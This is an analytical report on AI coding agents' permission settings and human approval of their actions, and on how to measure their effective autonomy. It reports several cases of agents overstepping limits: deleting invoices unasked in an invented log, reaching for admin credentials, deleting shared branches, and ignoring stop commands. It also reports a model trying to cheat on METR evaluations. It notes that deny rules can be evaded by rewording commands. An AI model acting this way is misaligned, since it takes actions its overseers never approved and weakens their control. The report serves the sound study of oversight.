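| Mode | Allowed without asking the user | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and running read-only commands | The program asks the user |
| Accept edits | Also editing files and using common file commands in the project folder | The program asks the user |
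| Plan | Reading and exploring | No edits until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Reading, editing in the project folder, and most actions that the second model accepts | The program blocks the action, and asks the user after repeated blocks |
| Don't ask | Reading, and anything that somebody has approved in advance | The program refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no review | The program still stops a few actions, such as deleting the user's home folder |

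"Don't ask" is hard to rank against the other modes because it combines high autonomy with narrow permission. The agent never waits for a person, so every action it takes has high autonomy on the OECD's scale, but it can often do less than in Manual mode. Anthropic recommends "Don't ask" for automated checks and other restricted settings where someone can define the allowed actions beforehand.

People can add rules about particular tools and commands to any mode. An "allow" rule normally lets a call through without approval, an "ask" rule requires approval, and a "deny" rule blocks the call. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. If the hotel group denies all commands for a cloud service, the engineer can't use a narrower allow rule to permit one harmless command. In bypass permissions mode, allow rules have no effect, but deny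 rules still block calls.

Anthropic writes that these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". By contrast, the instruction for a task only influences what the model tries to do, as does CLAUDE.md, a file in which a team can leave standing guidance for the agent. If the engineer writes "don't email guests until I've read the text", and the email tool has no ask or deny rule, the basic permission rules don't make the agent wait. It will probably comply, since models are generally good at following clear instructions, but the instruction doesn't prevent it from sending the email.

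An ordinary instruction has more force in auto mode than in other modes, because the second model treats a boundary stated in the conversation as a reason to block matching actions, even ones it would otherwise allow. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the restriction lasts until the user lifts it, and the agent can't lift it by deciding for itself that the review has happened. But the second model finds the boundary by rereading the conversation, not by checking a stored rule, so the boundary can disappear if the program shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

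Approvals in conversation have to be more specific than prohibitions. For example, the second model by default blocks a "force push", which overwrites a shared history of code changes. To remove the block, the user has to name the branch of code as well as tell the agent "you can force-push". The approval then covers only one force push unless the user makes clear that it is a standing one. This seems sensible, because an agent that reads an approval too broadly could destroy somebody's work, which is worse than the time wasted when it reads a prohibition too broadly.

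An enforced rule applies only to commands that match its wording. For example, a rule that denies commands beginning with `git push` stops the usual way of uploading code, but doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore warns that such rules cover the form of a command that the agent usually produces and are not a security boundary around the program. A sandbox is harder to get around because the operating system restricts where commands can write and whether they can reach the network, however the agent words them. By default, though, the agent can retry a command outside the sandbox if the approval rules allow it. A stricter setting removes that option.

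OpenAI's Codex also keeps its sandbox separate from its approval settings, and its optional reviewer agent resembles Claude Code's auto mode. In both products, "approved" in a log could therefore mean that either a person or another AI system approved the action.

For the booking website, the hotel group should probably put the firmest limits on the actions at the bottom of the table. It could withhold the credentials for deleting invoices, so the agent can only recommend deletion. An ask rule on the refund tool would make the agent wait for consent. A request to keep the code tidy can stay in CLAUDE.md, because little harm is done if the agent sometimes ignores it.

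### Levels in the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues applied Feng and colleagues' five levels to all 30 agents in their index. They used public documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers, and in some cases created accounts to look at the interface, but they didn't run experiments to see how the agents behaved. A second annotator checked each entry, and developers had four weeks to send corrections, though only 4 of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Because the levels mostly reflect what developers publish about their products, they are evidence of intended rather than effective autonomy.

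Most of the agents had a range of levels. Four examples show how differently these ranges arise:

| Agent | Levels | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 2 to 4 | One chat interface covers simple questions and actions on websites, with approval for sensitive steps such as checkout |
| Claude Code | 1 to 4 | The user can choose plan mode or automatic approval |
| Perplexity Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent | 4 to 5 | The agent proceeds alone once the user has given it a task |
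| HubSpot Breeze, a platform for building business agents | 1 to 3 during design, 5 when deployed with automatic triggers | A person configures the agent, and events such as a change in a database can later start it |

Turn-based chat assistants were mostly at autonomy levels 1 to 3, while browser agents were at 4 or 5. Staufer and colleagues also found that autonomy varied by type of action. Some coding agents ask before editing files or running commands, whereas some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. They warn that a wide range of autonomy can confuse users of chat assistants, who may not realise that a request will cause the agent to act on a real website.

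Staufer and colleagues report a "design/deployment autonomy split" on business platforms. Customers build agents mostly by hand, with AI assistance at level 1 or 2 on 8 of the 13 platforms. Once deployed, agents from 6 of the platforms often operate at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email and with no human involved in the task.

The lower figure describes how much help the customer gets with building an agent, and the higher one describes the finished agent, so the gap between them isn't evidence that agents end up more autonomous than their designers intended. If a HubSpot customer sets up an agent to update records automatically every night, level 5 may be what the customer intended. A platform's level depends on the phase being assessed, which is a good reason to record the phase along with the level.

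The higher figures are also closer to a maximum than to typical use. For platforms, the annotators rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, so an agent there reaches level 5 only if somebody has chosen less supervision. A range such as Claude Code's 1 to 4 likewise shows which levels the settings allow, but not how often people use each one. The index closed at the end of 2025, before auto mode became Claude Code's usual starting point. A default can move from near the bottom of a range to near the top without changing the range itself.

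The index also defines level 5 slightly differently from the original. Feng and colleagues give the user of a level 5 agent an emergency off switch, but the index's instructions to annotators describe a user with no means of involvement. This matters in practice because Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents, including HubSpot Breeze, even though they can run autonomously. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A customer who wants to supervise such an agent closely would have to build in approval steps beforehand.

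## How does effective autonomy come to differ from what was intended?

The hotel group in the earlier example wanted its booking agent to edit a test copy freely but get consent for refunds, emails and releases. During a run, the agent could have more or less independence than intended, sometimes without anyone changing a setting. The table shows how this could happen, again with invented details.

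| Mechanism | What the hotel group intended | What happens during the run | Effective autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without scrutiny | The engineer decides on each refund | The engineer approves forty refunds without reading them | Higher |
| Broad credentials | Only a person deletes invoices | The agent's database password also permits deletion, and the agent uses it | Higher |
| Limits given only as instructions | The engineer reads every email first | The agent decides that a short apology needs no review | Higher |
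| Lost instructions | The same limit lasts for the whole run | The program shortens the conversation and drops the limit | Higher |
| Loosened settings | The engineer reviews every command | An hour in, the engineer chooses "don't ask again" | Higher |
| Speed | The engineer watches the tests and can stop them | A test script wipes a shared database in two seconds | Higher |
| Sub-agents | The main agent asks before releasing the fix | It passes the release to a sub-agent that doesn't have to ask | Higher |
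| Unnecessary questions | The agent edits the test copy alone | It keeps asking which repair the engineer prefers | Lower |
| Interruptions | The agent edits the test copy alone | The engineer watches and stops it twice | Lower |

Most of these raise autonomy, probably because supervision takes effort and lapses when nobody makes that effort.

### Approval without scrutiny

When someone approves a request without reading it, as with the fortieth request in the earlier example, the agent's effective autonomy rises even though its settings stay the same.

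People may do this partly because of automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Darapaneni and colleagues give two examples. In a 1999 flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

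According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), one way to measure the bias is to count cases where a person starts with the right answer and then abandons it for the system's wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the rate of switching to wrong AI advice was 9.0% or lower in both groups.

Approving an agent's action is a slightly different task. The engineer usually hasn't worked out the right command before the request arrives, so the more likely failure is that they never form their own answer, not that they abandon one. Effort probably matters too. The International AI Safety Report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an AI-assisted annotation task. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. Refusing an agent's request usually takes more work than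 approving it, because a user who refuses has to find another way to get the job done.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Anthropic infers that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone can't establish this, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they are capable of pushing back. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so the two rates are hard to compare.

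A better test uses requests that people should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's second model blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

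One reason to discount this result is that Anthropic published it to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. Each of them saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached fifty requests may have approved requests quickly from the start. Still, the testers rejected so few dangerous commands overall that real users could reject three times as many and still approve more than half.

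People who don't work in software did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those 7. The approval requests were few and in plain language, which probably helped.

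Not all of the other approvals were careless. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People clicking by reflex would have approved both equally often. Some participants probably read the request to call the airport and liked the idea. If so, they made the decision themselves, and the agent's effective autonomy was low even though it had gone beyond its task.

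Another 35 participants wrote standing rules beforehand for four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that had no rules and reviewed each action individually. The study can't show why the approval rates differed, and some of the rule-writing group joined later without random assignment. Participants felt firmly in control under every arrangement.

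Many developers admit that they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The real figures are probably worse, since people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

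In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that those who check an agent's code carefully also check its actions carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference isn't statistically significant. Code review can't make up for approving an action without reading it, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

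Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more requests without close review, so approval steps may offer less protection as people delegate more. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use doesn't seem to fully explain it.

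### What the request shows

Reading an approval request carefully only helps if the request contains enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports only cover cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often such requests cause harm. But according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line.

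Sometimes a request doesn't contain the information a person needs to judge it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose the booking agent asks to copy some guests' details into a report, and an hour later asks to send the report to a supplier. Each request looks harmless, but the two actions together disclose private data. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, imagines a record of forty-seven approvals that doesn't show where they lead. In such a run, the agent chooses the combination of actions on its own, even though a person judges each one.

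People can also interact often with an agent without evaluating its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or faulty code that passed the available checks. Participants easily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent faults while feeling highly confident, either because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the fault or because they misread the evidence of it. In earlier interviews with 12 AI users, one described long exchanges in which their own replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a demand to fix something.

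### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, reports Passi and Singh's fieldwork on what supervising agents involves in practice. They observed a computational biology team that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary laboratory tasks. They distinguish between steering the agent beforehand, monitoring a run as it happens, and auditing it afterwards.

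In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's normal method is to average the results for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The team found the mistake only when it audited how the agent had reached the answer.

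The team intended the agent to follow the laboratory's method, but the agent chose its own. Anyone who checked only the answer would have left the method entirely to the agent. Checking the method can be slow, though. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

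Monitoring has the same problem, and there is less time to do it. The lead researcher showed Passi and Singh a quick check for another task, a plot of a walking fly's two front legs, which should move in alternation. If they don't, something has already gone wrong in the analysis. The plot is much easier to follow than a scrolling log, but it doesn't reveal every error. The programming language Python starts counting from 0 and MATLAB starts from 1, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible.

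The team debated how much to steer the agent by specifying the method in its instructions. When the instructions were short, the agent decided more of the method itself and made some wrong assumptions. A user who leaves out a step because it seems obvious may unintentionally leave that choice to the agent. But long instructions required the scientists to do much of the thinking in advance, which defeats part of the purpose of delegating.

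Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see what it does and have enough control over it. They think builders neglect knowledge and visibility partly because a confirmation request is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Their examples come from one laboratory, whose team ran tests and examined the records afterwards instead of watching agents live. The fieldwork therefore supports their claims about auditing better than their claims about monitoring, which rely more on argument and other people's studies.

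### Broad access and weak instructions

Credentials that allow more than the task requires don't raise autonomy until the agent uses them. If they cover actions the designer meant to reserve for a person, nothing forces the agent to stop before taking those actions. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

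Spare credentials also reduce an agent's need to ask a person for missing access. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Most users would expect it to ask them instead.

Limits that exist only as instructions depend on how the agent interprets them. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user probably intended to delegate minor tidying, but the agent went further and made a decision about other people's work.

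A second model that checks for consent can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and the second model let about nine of them (17%) through. The sample is small, so the percentage is rough. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission.

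An agent can lose even a clear instruction during a long run, because a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. Huang mentions an email agent whose memory system lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions but not carry them out. Such an agent has little autonomy over deletions at the start of the run and a lot by the end, though nobody decided to change it. It is unclear how often this happens. A quarter of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported losing progress after an unexpected context reset, but that figure doesn't measure how often agents lose the limits set for them.

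### Changes while the agent works

A user who tires of permission requests can switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for commands. If a user does this deliberately, the autonomy they intend the agent to have rises along with its effective autonomy. But if the company expected the user to review every command, the agent now has more autonomy than the company intended.

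Effective autonomy can also differ from what the user intended if a new rule covers more than they realise. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python, which can do almost anything on the computer. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it. An engineer who switches from auto mode to Manual to be more careful may therefore let Python scripts run without review.

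Monitoring and vetoes also work only if a person can react in time. During one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand parts of a computing cluster. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, but a person watching the log would probably have noticed too late. If an action finishes before anyone can object, an agent with what the OECD calls medium autonomy has high autonomy in practice. Even a timely objection may fail. Huang describes an agent that kept deleting emails after its user had sent several stop commands.

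Passi and Singh point out that an agent loses most of its practical value if it waits for a careful review of every action. People therefore have a strong incentive to review quickly or not at all. Darapaneni and colleagues go further and argue that a person can't approve each action of an agent that plans and acts across a long task. This seems slightly overstated, because a program can make an agent wait for as long as necessary.

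Sub-agents make it harder to tell who asked for what. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be. A task that no person requested can therefore look authorised, so auto mode reviews the task before the sub-agent starts. People also have trouble following sub-agents. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that you can't really perceive what sub-agents are doing or which instructions they are using. A user who follows the main agent closely may not be involved in much of the work.

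As Pustozerova and colleagues note, attackers can influence agents too, and an attacker's instructions can widen what an agent does without approval.

### When agents have less autonomy than intended

Agents sometimes stop to ask when their settings would let them continue. If the booking agent may edit the test copy on its own but asks the engineer to choose between two repairs, a person makes a decision that the design left to the agent. Many users would welcome the question. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But if the engineer left the agent to work overnight, it may stop within minutes and do nothing more until they return in the morning.

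Automatic review can have a similar effect. The early version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. A single block usually doesn't involve a person, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. But repeated blocks bring the user back in, even if they chose auto mode to avoid interruptions.

Users also interrupt agents that are free to continue. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Much of this supervision therefore seems intended to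 get the work right rather than to prevent damage.

An interruption lowers effective autonomy without changing the settings, while some users change the settings too. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* normally runs three or four sessions in auto mode at once and checks on them when he needs to, but he returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. That switch lowers intended autonomy, and it also lowers effective autonomy, at least if he reads the requests.

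### Could the person have refused?

Someone could object that approving an action without reviewing it is still human control, because the person could have said no. Similarly, a manager who signs a contract without reading it is still the one who signed it.

The usual reply is that refusal requires time, information and authority. An engineer who gets a hundred requests an hour doesn't have time to study them, and could learn little from a request to run `python3 setup.py`. A junior employee may be able to click "refuse" but have no real authority to delay work that their manager expects by the evening. Passi and Singh warn that such people become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others shaped. They recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent and give those people time and training.

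The objection is right that an approval step has some value even when people use it badly. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, all of which would have gone through without an approval step or other check. The objection can also be right about responsibility, since an engineer who gets ten clearly worded requests a day and has full authority to refuse them has little excuse for not reading them.

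But this engineer's negligence doesn't make the agent less independent. Nobody assessed its actions before it took them, just as nobody does when the person approving them has no realistic chance to refuse. The reply is therefore right about effective autonomy, which is high in both cases. Responsibility differs because the engineer had what they needed to do the job, while the junior employee was relying on an approval step that other people had set up and that couldn't work.

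## How can effective autonomy be measured?

Effective autonomy depends partly on what people noticed during a run, which no log records. But a log can give indirect evidence if it lists each action with its time and every human instruction, approval, refusal and stop command. An investigator can compute at least five measures from such a log.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
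| Actions since the last human input | At each action, count the earlier actions the agent has taken since a person last gave an instruction, answered a request or interrupted | The size of each action (a script that changes a thousand records counts once) |
| Time since the last human input | At each action, take the time since that same input | Whether the agent was working or waiting |
| Share of individually approved actions | Divide the actions that a person approved one by one by all actions | Whether the person read the requests, and which actions nobody approved |
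| Share of reversible actions | Divide the actions that somebody could undo by all actions | How much harm the irreversible actions did |
| Stop delay | Take the time from a person's stop command to the agent's halt | How long the person took to notice the problem |

### A worked example

The invented log below continues the booking-website example. The engineer gives the agent its task at 14:00, then does other work while approval requests appear in a corner of the screen. The intended levels are the ones the hotel group chose earlier. The approval column gives the time between the agent's request and the engineer's click.

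| No. | Time | Action | Intended autonomy | Engineer's approval | Since last human input | Effective above intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01 | Reads the website's code | High | Not needed | 0 actions, 1 min | No |
| 2 | 14:07 | Edits a copy of the code | High | Not needed | 1 action, 7 min | No |
| 3 | 14:12 | Tests the copy | High | Not needed | 2 actions, 12 min | No |
| 4 | 14:20 | Releases the fix | Low | After 3 minutes | 0 actions, 0 min | Probably not |
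| 5 | 14:26 | Opens guests' booking records | Low | After 45 seconds | 0 actions, 0 min | Probably not |
| 6 | 14:35 | Refunds guest A | Low | After 30 seconds | 0 actions, 0 min | Probably not |
| 7 | 14:36 | Refunds guest B | Low | After 2 seconds | 0 actions, 0 min | Probably |
| 8 | 14:37 | Refunds guest C | Low | After 1 second | 0 actions, 0 min | Probably |
| 9 | 14:40 | Emails guest A | Low | After 40 seconds | 0 actions, 0 min | Probably not |
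| 10 | 14:41 | Emails guest B | Low | After 2 seconds | 0 actions, 0 min | Unclear |
| 11 | 14:42 | Emails guest C | Low | After 1 second | 0 actions, 0 min | Unclear |
| 12 | 14:43 | Deletes three incorrect invoices | None | Never requested | 1 action, 1 min | Yes |

Effective autonomy clearly exceeds intended autonomy in row 12. The hotel group wanted the agent only to recommend deletions, but its database password also let it make them, and it permanently deleted three invoices without asking.

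The two measures that count from the last human input do not show this. Both are highest in row 3, at two actions and twelve minutes, when the agent tests a copy it was free to test. At the deletion, they are one action and one minute, because the engineer had just approved an email. By these measures alone, the engineer was supervising the deletion more closely than the test.

The engineer approved 8 of the 12 actions, or 67%. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on agents for chemistry, proposes a stricter version of this measure, which divides the number of mandatory human checks by the number of consequential decisions. If rows 4 to 12 are the consequential ones, the run looks even better, at 8 out of 9, or 89%. If there were thirty more refunds, each approved separately, the score would rise to 38 out of 39, or 97%, although the deletion would be just as bad.

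Agents can also do serious harm in real sessions where users approve their actions. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Approvals are therefore weak evidence that an agent did no serious harm. The comparison doesn't show that manual approval causes harm, because users chose their own modes and the sample contains only flagged sessions.

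Four of the twelve actions in the invented log (rows 1 to 4), or 33%, are easy to reverse. Row 5 is hard to classify because opening the records changes nothing, but nobody can undo the agent's exposure to private data. Counting it as reversible raises the share to 42%. Either way, the measure treats the deletion and an apologetic email as equally irreversible.

Suppose the engineer notices the deletion at 14:43:20 and presses stop, and the agent halts four seconds later. Four seconds is a good stop delay, but the deletion took less than a second. In most runs nobody presses stop, so there is no delay to measure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests examining the whole handover from agent to person, including how long the person takes to acknowledge the problem and gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

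Listing the irreversible actions that nobody approved would help the investigator more here than any of the five numbers. In this log, the only such action is row 12. Someone has to decide which actions are reversible, and the list would miss rows 7 and 8, which were approved, although the approval probably meant little.

### Other published measures

Some published measures combine or refine these counts. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a framework for measuring how much an organisation uses AI, adds up the steps an agent takes without user intervention and the hours it spends actively working, with a chosen weight for each. It then takes the logarithm of the total so that a twenty-hour run doesn't dominate the result. This may be reasonable for tracking how much work a company delegates, but it would mislead an investigator, because a single unapproved deletion adds one step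 and almost no time.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the actions in each run that need a person's approval because the program can't show that they comply with a security policy. It also reports the share of tasks an agent can complete with no more than a given number of approvals. An agent that plans around restricted data can finish more tasks with fewer requests. The calculation assumes that the person would approve each request, so it measures how often the agent has to ask, not how people respond.

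*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores agents by inspecting the code that runs them, without using logs or running the agent on a task. This is cheaper and less risky than a test run, but the score describes what the design allows, so it would be the same whether an engineer reads every refund request or none.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's February 2026 study is probably the most detailed public attempt to measure autonomy in real use. It combines two sources with different weaknesses. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude. Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same run, so it can't count actions since the last human input. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but nearly all of them involve software.

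For the API sample, Claude judged whether a person was involved in each tool call, based on the call, the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It found some human involvement in 73% of calls and at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, in 80%. The 73% figure is an upper bound because a conversation can contain a person's words when nobody is directing the agent. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages processes a lot of text from people who aren't supervising it.

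In the sample, 0.8% of the calls (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because Anthropic counted individual calls, this percentage gives more weight to long coding jobs than to short tasks. A coding agent that makes a hundred small edits contributes a hundred calls, while an agent that sends one email contributes one or two.

These figures are also separate averages, so they don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved, which is what the filter in the worked example checks. From the averages alone, the share of calls that were both irreversible and unsupervised could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%.

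Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

The main measure in Claude Code was how long the agent worked in each turn. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The rise to more than 45 minutes mentioned earlier occurred only in the longest turn in every thousand, and it partly reversed after mid-January. Anthropic thinks this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If so, the fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone trusted the agent less.

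The study's comparison of new and experienced users needs similar care. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so experienced users may have used automatic approval more partly because people gradually changed a setting they disliked. They may have interrupted more often because they watched more closely or because they attempted harder tasks. Anthropic found that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

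Claude Code also limited its own autonomy by asking for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Counting approvals alone would miss this human involvement. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments, so the questions were not necessarily all good ones.

### Later data and other developers

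A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. This count is close to the first measure in the table, although it seems to leave out any approvals the user clicked along the way.

The follow-up also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took about eight actions per message when users made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions. Action counts alone don't show who chose the approach, which can differ a lot between two runs of ten actions. But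 Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity and where agents presumably have the most autonomy.

By August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off. Auto mode has since become the default for many Claude Code users, and in October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps on several plans. The share of individually approved actions will probably become a less useful measure, since there will be fewer human approvals to count.

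Data from outside Anthropic is scarcer. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, analyzes Claude Code activity at companies that are customers of Jellyfish, a software analytics company. The median session lasted one minute, and about one in a thousand lasted 94 minutes or more. The method cannot record durations shorter than one minute, so the median is consistent with Anthropic's figure of 45 seconds. The longest sessions are harder to compare with Anthropic's longest turns, because a session can contain several turns.

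Agents weren't always busy during long runs. In a small sample, jellyfishresearch found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish, and another that only checked something every ten minutes. The analysis also puts 83% of the longest turns in a "low supervision" group, in which a person was active for at most 30% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the analysis defines a turn as the time between one human input and the next, so it isn't clear how a person could be active during one. It is also impossible to tell from the records whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding context.

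OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed tasks on their own for the company's researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These success rates mainly show where delegation works rather than how independently agents act, because an agent that fails after six unsupervised hours has been as independent as one that succeeds.

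Other figures from the same report are more informative about supervision. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching agents, one at a time, could watch less than a fifth of that work. This gives a rough upper limit on close attention without requiring anyone to interpret approval clicks.

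Smaller companies have begun to count interventions too. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of the Zafin AIOS system, reports an average of 2.9 human interventions per request and a median of 2. Anthropic's staff averaged 3.3 interventions per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August. The two averages are probably similar by coincidence, because a request and a session are different units and each company used its own definition of an intervention.

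### Why a time horizon doesn't measure autonomy in use

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure that people often mistake for autonomy. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of five hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert five hours, though the agent itself might need only twenty minutes.

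According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the time horizon at 80% reliability on METR's chart reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR's June result for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was much less clear because it depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup (METR, 2026). In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

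However accurate these values are, they measure what a model can do when nobody helps or interrupts it. If the engineer switched off all approvals instead of approving every command, the booking agent's effective autonomy would be very different, but its time horizon would stay the same because the model would be the same.

The time horizon is also an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

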